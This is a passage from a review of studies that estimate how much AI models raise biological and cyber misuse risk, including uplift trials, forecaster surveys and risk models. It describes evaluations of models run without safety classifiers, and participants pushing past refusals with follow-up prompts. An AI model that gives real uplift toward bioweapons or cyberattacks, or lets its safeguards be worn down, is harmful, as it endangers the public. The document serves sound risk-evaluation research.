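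| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work: without AI | With AI | Attempts a year per million people: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Righetti then allows for attackers whom the police or practical obstacles would stop, and assumes a 20% chance that a completed attack grows into an epidemic. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

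AI also changes which group contributes the most risk. When Righetti's central values are multiplied together, people with doctorates account for roughly 70% of the risk without AI but less than 20% with it, while the graduates' share rises to more than 60%. The graduates start from a low success rate, but there are so many of them that an elevenfold increase in that rate, together with twice as many attempts, outweighs the doubling among people with doctorates. The earlier invented example used the same formula with different numbers, and there a tenfold uplift for novices added slightly less risk than a 1.5-fold uplift for experts.

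Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people and for the deaths an epidemic would cause, but poor for laboratory success, attempt rates and the chance that an attack spreads. The 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with AI. It is reassuring that these figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers may have stayed near the estimates they were shown.

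In this model, persistence affects the success rate. Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year, based on past terrorist plots, a survey and comparisons with ordinary activities such as dieting. An AI system that helped only people willing to work for a year would therefore reach very few attackers. To raise a group's success rate much, it would have to help the larger number who give up after three to six months.

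### Costs, benchmark scores and adoption in cyber models

Cyberattacks are common enough that modellers can start from records of what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. They argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse" at stages of an attack that used to be too demanding for most people. By cost they mean time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack against many targets.

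One method starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. An analyst identifies the stages of each attack where a lack of resources, such as time or knowledge, holds attackers back, then tests how far an AI model reduces the resources needed. Attacker profiles matter here because different attackers lack different things. A novice gains most when an attack requires less knowledge, while a skilled gang may care more about saving time or reaching more victims. In a risk estimate, easier attacks could mean more attempts as well as more successes.

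The paper proposes combining the savings into a single score, but it mainly reports the share of tasks the model solved, along with a chart of the stages at which savings might occur. The share of tasks solved doesn't measure how much the model saves an attacker. Solving the same task might save an expert ten minutes and a novice several years of study, with very different effects on risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes an attempt to link AI test scores to financial losses. The researchers defined nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success in a world without useful AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve increasingly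 difficult tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which each contain 40 hacking tasks. A simulation repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

The researchers asked for the chance of success at each step of an attack given success at the one before, which avoids the crudest form of the mistake of treating the steps as independent. But their estimate treats each step as either a success or a failure. In a real attack, a clumsy success, such as getting in but leaving traces, makes the later steps harder.

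Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI models of late 2025. They generally rose further in a second calculation, which assumed models able to solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since late 2025, so the second calculation is probably closer to what current models can do. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently give more help to either low-skilled or highly skilled attackers.

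Most of these results rest on little human judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The AI also assessed the ransomware scenario, where its estimates for individual steps were close to the humans'. But the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The estimated total losses in the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

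The model found that AI reduces the amount of top-level espionage, but part of this apparent fall is probably an artefact of how the imaginary experts, played by an AI, expressed uncertainty. They reasoned that AI tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers, which is plausible. However, they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. When a range includes a small chance of very high values, cutting off those values lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same.

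Several other gaps affect the estimates for novices in particular. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so there is little public data on success rates for any type of attacker. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing rely on scores from technical puzzles. The risk model also leaves out any response by defenders and assumes that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. A ratio is useless for an attack that novices do not yet carry out, because any multiple of zero is zero. The modeller must instead guess the number of future attacks with no past rate to start from. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but hope that specific numbers will help experts find out where they disagree.

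The estimates also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) had already criticised tests of AI hacking for neglecting whether attackers adopt the tools. They argue that a benchmark measures what a model can do, but risk also depends on how often people use it for harm and how much damage follows. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims, is easy for unskilled people to use, or helps them get past defences.

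The share of novices who use AI can change an estimate considerably. If one novice in ten uses AI, and it makes that person ten times as likely to succeed, the success rate for the whole group rises only 1.9-fold. In the earlier invented example, this would add 0.009 successes a year, compared with 0.09 if every novice used AI.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, even though AI can write fluent, personal emails at almost no cost. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers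 write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better writing would not help those scammers.

The evidence from phishing is suggestive but limited. Counts of complaints and attacks do not show who wrote the emails, attackers may be slow to adopt AI, and the figures predate AI systems that can carry out much of an attack themselves. Even so, the evidence matters for the quantitative model, in which amateur phishing has the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025. The imaginary experts justified that increase partly by saying that AI can write personalised emails. A modeller who accepts Lukošiūtė and Swanda's reasoning should expect a smaller increase, unless AI also helps amateurs with the rest of the operation.

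### What forecasters made of a laboratory trial

Trials of AI assistance measure the success rate, or only some of the steps behind it, so somebody has to judge what a result means for overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to make this judgement, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They first predicted the result of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025.

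| Median prediction or result | Completed all three tasks with the internet alone | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. In the trial, the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, overestimated the novices most, perhaps because experts forget how hard a skill was to learn. Biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. But the groups of forecasters were small, and none of the institute's tests found a statistically significant difference between their predictions.

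The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial result. 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

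The result surprised most of the forecasters but changed their view of the risk only slightly. This may be because they expected AI to become more useful. They predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of the group with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These increases are modest, however. Another possible reason is that the outbreak question also covered accidents and skilled attackers, about whom a trial of novices provides little information.

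Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial in which newer models produced a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the internet-only group. Under that assumption, the median outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%.

The formula may explain why a fivefold uplift would only slightly more than double the risk. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, and all other sources for the remaining 0.2. Multiplying the novices' share by five raises the total to 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten raises the total to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently. A model that helped novices so much would probably help trained people too, and success at three laboratory tasks is far from enough to cause an outbreak.

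The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group. Their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, since most of them had overestimated how much AI would help in the trial.

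## What biology studies show about help for novices

Until 2025, most studies of whether AI could help people misuse biology gave participants written tasks. In a study published in 2024 by RAND, a US research organisation, 36 experts, students and novices planned fictional biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with the internet and one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than plans made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models had their usual safeguards and refused some requests, so RAND could not separate what the models were capable of from what the safeguards allowed. RAND also could not determine whether anyone could have carried out a plan.

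OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, measured access to information. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and again neither gain was statistically significant. The trial could not measure whether better answers would have brought anyone closer to creating a threat. They might not have, if lack of information was not the main obstacle.

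Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025. Novices who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that trials like this were very small, some with 8 to 10 participants. The scores were also for written plans, and a plan can earn most of the marks but still fail because of one missing step.

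### The Active Site trial

None of these studies tested anyone in a laboratory. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities. But according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, it was unclear at the time whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

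Active Site, the nonprofit whose results surprised the forecasters, ran its trial that summer. It recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, a third from other scientific and technical subjects, and the rest mostly from the humanities. These novices resembled the lone actor with a science degree more than the debt-ridden extortionist.

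An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The participants then came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help a novice without these filters, and an ordinary customer at the time might have got less help.

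The five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some they did not need. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

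| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The figures for individual tasks come from Active Site's own summary. The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed all three core tasks.

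The same few people seem to have succeeded at several tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success with the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet-only group would have completed the core tasks. The actual shares were roughly two and three times as large, respectively. Nine successes are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it is what a modeller would expect if a capable minority accounts for most successes. It is also another reason not to multiply average success rates along an attack chain.

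Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had separately estimated that 1% of science graduates could do the laboratory work for a biological attack without AI. The 6.6% in the trial is much higher, but it is for different work. Active Site simplified some tasks, supplied all the materials, and did not ask anyone to connect the steps into a single project.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

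The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore roughly compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio to about 1.2.

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 150 people would usually be enough to detect a gap that wide. But if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

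So the result doesn't rule out that AI helped, but it makes some larger effects unlikely for these models, tasks and people, including the tenfold uplift for novices in the earlier invented example. If AI increased laboratory success by 2.53 times, the gain found in Anthropic's planning trial, that effect would be near the upper edge of the range consistent with the data.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. For the three core tasks, the estimated multiplier was slightly lower, at 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact because so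 few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than one registered in advance.

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These results are not independent, because the same people appear at multiple steps and someone who reaches the fifth step must already have passed the fourth. A model of how far each participant got is a better guide, and it gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

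The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

It is unclear how much partial progress matters in an attack. Someone who is further along after eight weeks might finish in twelve, in which case the trial ended too early to measure all of the uplift. Many attackers would have stopped by then, if Righetti's estimates of persistence are right. But making progress might keep people going, and a trial that pays participants by the hour can't measure that effect.

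### How the novices used AI in the laboratory

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn cell handling better from a demonstration than from text.

As the weeks went by, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users. The researchers suspect that participants lacked the skill to get good answers, but perhaps the models couldn't have helped them much more.

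Experience in biology did not clearly change the benefit either. The team could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The results therefore don't settle Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with some training gain more than complete beginners.

The trial's conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, but could study at night, ask a knowledgeable friend or post a question on a forum, all of which Active Site prohibited. A member of the research team writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the work and had a representative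 on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier, smaller laboratory study suggested more uplift. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory biology and asked them to make bacteria produce a human protein, a common exercise that takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three people in the ChatGPT group succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one in the other group.

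This is very weak evidence of uplift. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Second attempts narrowed the gap. By the end, four people had succeeded with ChatGPT and two or three without it; the paper's figures are inconsistent on the second number.

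Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. This was reasonable in a pilot meant to show how to run such studies, but it means neither group worked as a lone attacker would.

The researchers' observations may be more useful than their counts. In early sessions they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak, expecting untrained people to prefer it. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but some of its answers were long enough to slow people down. The Los Alamos team concluded that studies of this kind should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because they will rarely have enough participants for a reliable statistical test.

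### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers) gave novices biology problems from eight sets of tests to solve at a computer. In some, participants had to identify which of several statements about a laboratory problem were true. Others required hours of programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

Novices who used AI did much better than novices with the internet alone, though they still got more than four in five answers wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an increase of 12 percentage points, or roughly 3.5-fold. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is higher because it compares odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one, rather than accuracy.

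The questions were hard for experts too, and novices with AI outscored them on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about working with human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. The exception was molecular biology, where novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

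The experts had much less time, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, whereas novices could take up to an hour and a half on the same tests. An attacker may well have hours to spend on a problem, so the comparison fairly describes what a patient novice might produce, though it is a less fair measure of who knows more.

Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the coding problems, each either with AI or without it. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, which makes a small group more informative. But the written test results still depend on ten people, and some participants had worked on testing AI models, which might have made them better at using one than most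 of the public.

AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, on a long virology problem. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so there was less for AI to find. If that explains the result, AI may have helped in the other tests partly by locating the right source. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

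AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the novices' advantage may not be real.

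These results suggest that delegating a step to AI could be more dangerous than asking it for advice when the step takes place entirely on a computer. Of the novices with AI, 83% tried to check what the models told them at some point, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A novice who overrules a correct answer is less likely to succeed, and one who hands the whole step to AI has no opportunity to overrule it.

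Novices also trust wrong answers. When participants with AI said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without AI. In a laboratory, someone who confidently acts on a wrong answer could lose weeks and not know why.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. They had AI models check the comments participants wrote after each task for signs of difficulty. The suggested topics for those comments included moments when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but did not specifically include refusals, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count towards the 89.6%. The figure shows that safeguards seldom bothered people enough for them to write about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards have improved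 over time but remain imperfect, so a figure from mid-2025 may not describe current models.

### Where the laboratory advice went wrong

Participants in both the laboratory trial and the computer-based study used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot account for the difference in results. The novices' education does not explain it either, since the ten people who answered the written questions had less scientific training than most of Active Site's participants. Chan and colleagues take the two results as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

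That is probably part of the explanation. Another part is how the studies counted success. The computer-based study scored each question separately, so a novice who failed four could still raise the average with the fifth. Active Site's main outcome required success at three tasks in a row, each with many steps.

Active Site's participants also did some of their work at a computer, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that much of the difficulty began there. Their analysis, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio with researchers from RAND, draws on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, the only one at which the AI group did worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining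 them, and those who chose wrongly could not succeed however well they did the laboratory work.

| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People in the AI group | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Only 29 of the 60 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had credited 56 people with requesting the right materials, which made it look as though nearly four in five of those had failed through lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and the notebooks showed that they then used a wrong combination.

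Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan but didn't manage to carry it out. Some of the failures were due to poor practical skill and others to wrong advice. In the conversations, the models often recommended the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and a novice was unlikely to notice. The models also gave poor answers to vague or incomplete questions, which novices tend to ask.

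If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. This would have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%, well above the internet-only group's 18%. The true figure would probably have been lower, since people who choose the right pieces may also be more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans present the 41% as an upper limit and accept that some people with bad plans might have failed anyway.

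The reanalysis counted mistakes in choosing pieces only for the AI group, and people in the internet-only group must have made some too. Hong and colleagues had found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the notebooks showed that requests are a poor guide to what people used. It is therefore unclear whether the AI group had more bad plans, or how many more. But the reanalysis does show that mid-2025 models failed to help with a step that required no manual skill, where one would expect AI to be most useful.

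### What newer models might change

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Chan and colleagues cite other tests that also suggest this, in which AI agents outperformed the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment.

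No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site intends to repeat its study as AI improves, but such trials take months to plan and run. For now, anyone estimating what a novice could do with a current model has to extrapolate from results with models that are now more than a year old.

Tests of AI models without novices can narrow the uncertainty a little. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on each laboratory's actual decision. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often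 showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. But these were open research problems, and someone trying to repeat earlier work would face fewer such decisions. There may also be more than one sensible next experiment, so an agent that disagreed with the laboratory was not necessarily wrong.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI explains that ordinary lab work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas older tests relied on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. A novice whose cells look wrong needs help with this kind of evidence, so better performance on these tasks could matter more to them than a higher score on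 written questions.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before the reanalysis, some commentators took Active Site's result as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Others replied that the models were not good enough yet. The dispute affects how much threat modellers can rely on inexperience to stop an attacker, because AI that communicates in words might never supply tacit knowledge.

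Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who distinguished novices from "sub-experts", is a leading defender of the claim that the barrier exists. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which she discusses in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she criticises the view that a weapon-maker needs only biological materials, scientific knowledge and equipment. A written protocol reflects the equipment, supplies and even water of the laboratory that produced it. Someone working elsewhere has to adapt it, possibly without written guidance on what to change.

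Abi Olvera makes a related argument in Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*. Published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, and AI has made them quicker to find. Olvera reasons that if instructions had been the bottleneck, there should have been more attacks already. This argument is persuasive about instructions alone, but less so about an AI system that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which no published protocol could do.

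Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that the term “tacit knowledge” covers too much, and they group laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Handling liquids and keeping samples sterile take days to learn with supervision or weeks without. Following a long procedure in the right order, or recognising a common fault, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

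Many people have laboratory skills in biology. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of them learned it from teachers in institutions where staff would notice something odd. A lone attacker would have to manage without a teacher or hide the purpose of the lessons.

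Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use historical cases to argue that motivated amateurs can succeed without formal expertise. Their main case is the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb in 2011. They also cite attempts to write down the steps for producing viruses as evidence that words can convey more of the process than sceptics think. They worry that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create false confidence.

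One amateur's success with explosives doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemicals behave more predictably than living organisms. By contrast, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon before it turned to nerve gas.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of know-how as one thing. Zhang's taxonomy of attackers borrows three kinds from the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what experts could explain but usually don't, such as a trick left out of the published method. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members know different parts of the work.

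AI should be best at supplying weak tacit knowledge, because someone has often written it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems can already provide some tacit knowledge, and mentions that they can give advice over live video and audio. The Los Alamos volunteers found an early version of this distracting, but the technology has since improved. A person still has to practise a physical skill, though advice might shorten the practice. A lone attacker has no group to share communal knowledge with, and it is not known whether a team of AI agents could take the group's place.

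The Active Site trial supports each side on some points. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard, because scientists normally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet 55% of novices managed it in eight weeks with only the internet, which is strong evidence for Jia and her colleagues' claim about basic skills. Producing the virus was much harder, and only 12% succeeded without AI and 18% with it. That fits the sceptics' view, but nobody has published an analysis of that task like the one for assembling DNA, so bad plans may also have caused some of those failures.

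Repeating the trial with current models would test the sceptics' position more fairly. If novices received correct plans and most still failed in the laboratory, the most likely cause would be a lack of practical skill. If their success rate doubled, that would show that wrong advice had been much of the barrier. Neither result would apply directly to the lone actor with a science degree, who has no laboratory, unless participants also had to find one.

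## What cyber tests show, from advising a novice to doing the work

In a randomised trial that RAND began in September 2025, people with AI did not do clearly better on cyber challenges than people without it, even though the biology studies suggest that AI helps novices more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. By June 2026, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved all the same challenges for less than $20.

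### Novices with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND trial because there was little evidence about how AI affects attackers below expert level. In the trial, 157 people in several skill tiers attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The challenges ranged from network operations to finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

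On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

A trial of this size can produce an 18-point gain by chance. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and about 30% of them completed the chain. If AI made no difference, the two groups' completion rates would still differ by 18 points or more in about one trial in twelve. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because each of the two gains has its own margin of error. RAND calls this comparison limited evidence that novices gain more, and notes that other studies have also found AI narrowing the gap between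 weak and strong performers.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either. They also exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would raise the AI group's average completion time, and the true speed gain could be larger.

Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people (roughly 16, or about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. According to RAND, the refusals made participants less efficient. The same models might therefore have helped more without safeguards. The results are not directly comparable with those of the Active Site trial, whose participants used models without safety classifiers. Refusals seem to have hindered participants more here than in the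 computer-based biology study, although that study may have missed many refusals.

### Help to start and help to finish

AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every task in the chain.

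The difference between onboarding help and execution help matters more for long attacks than for short ones. In the invented example below, 100 novices attempt a multi-step attack. Onboarding help doubles the number who get past the first step, while execution help raises their chance of success at each later step.

| Kind of help | Pass the first step | Chance at each later step | Finish a chain with 4 later steps | Finish a chain with 10 later steps |
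|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.70 | 10 | 1 |
| Onboarding | 80 | 0.70 | 19 | 2 |
| Execution | 40 | 0.83 | 19 | 6 |

The two kinds of help give the same result on the short chain, but on the long one, onboarding only doubles the number who finish, while execution help multiplies it by more than five. The example probably overstates the benefit of onboarding, because people who need help with the first step are likely to be weaker at the later ones too.

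RAND's results look more like onboarding, since novices made gains on the easiest chain and almost nobody finished the harder ones. But the results would look much the same if each harder chain contained one step that neither the participants nor their chatbots could do.

Onboarding could still increase risk by changing who attempts an attack. Someone who would otherwise give up after ten minutes may keep going after a small early success. RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer. If AI does make attackers more persistent, the extortionist's profile should no longer list persistence as "unchanged". However, the evidence for this is indirect, and paid volunteers or students may stay with a hard task for reasons that an extortionist doesn't share.

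### A beginner in hacking competitions

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a small Austrian study, followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner, a computer science student who had never entered a hacking competition, used Cybersecurity AI, a free framework that lets a language model plan an attack and operate security tools. The student attempted five challenges from the previous year's national competition and solved four. For comparison, 29 people who had tried the same challenges, mostly without AI agents, completed a survey about how they had done.

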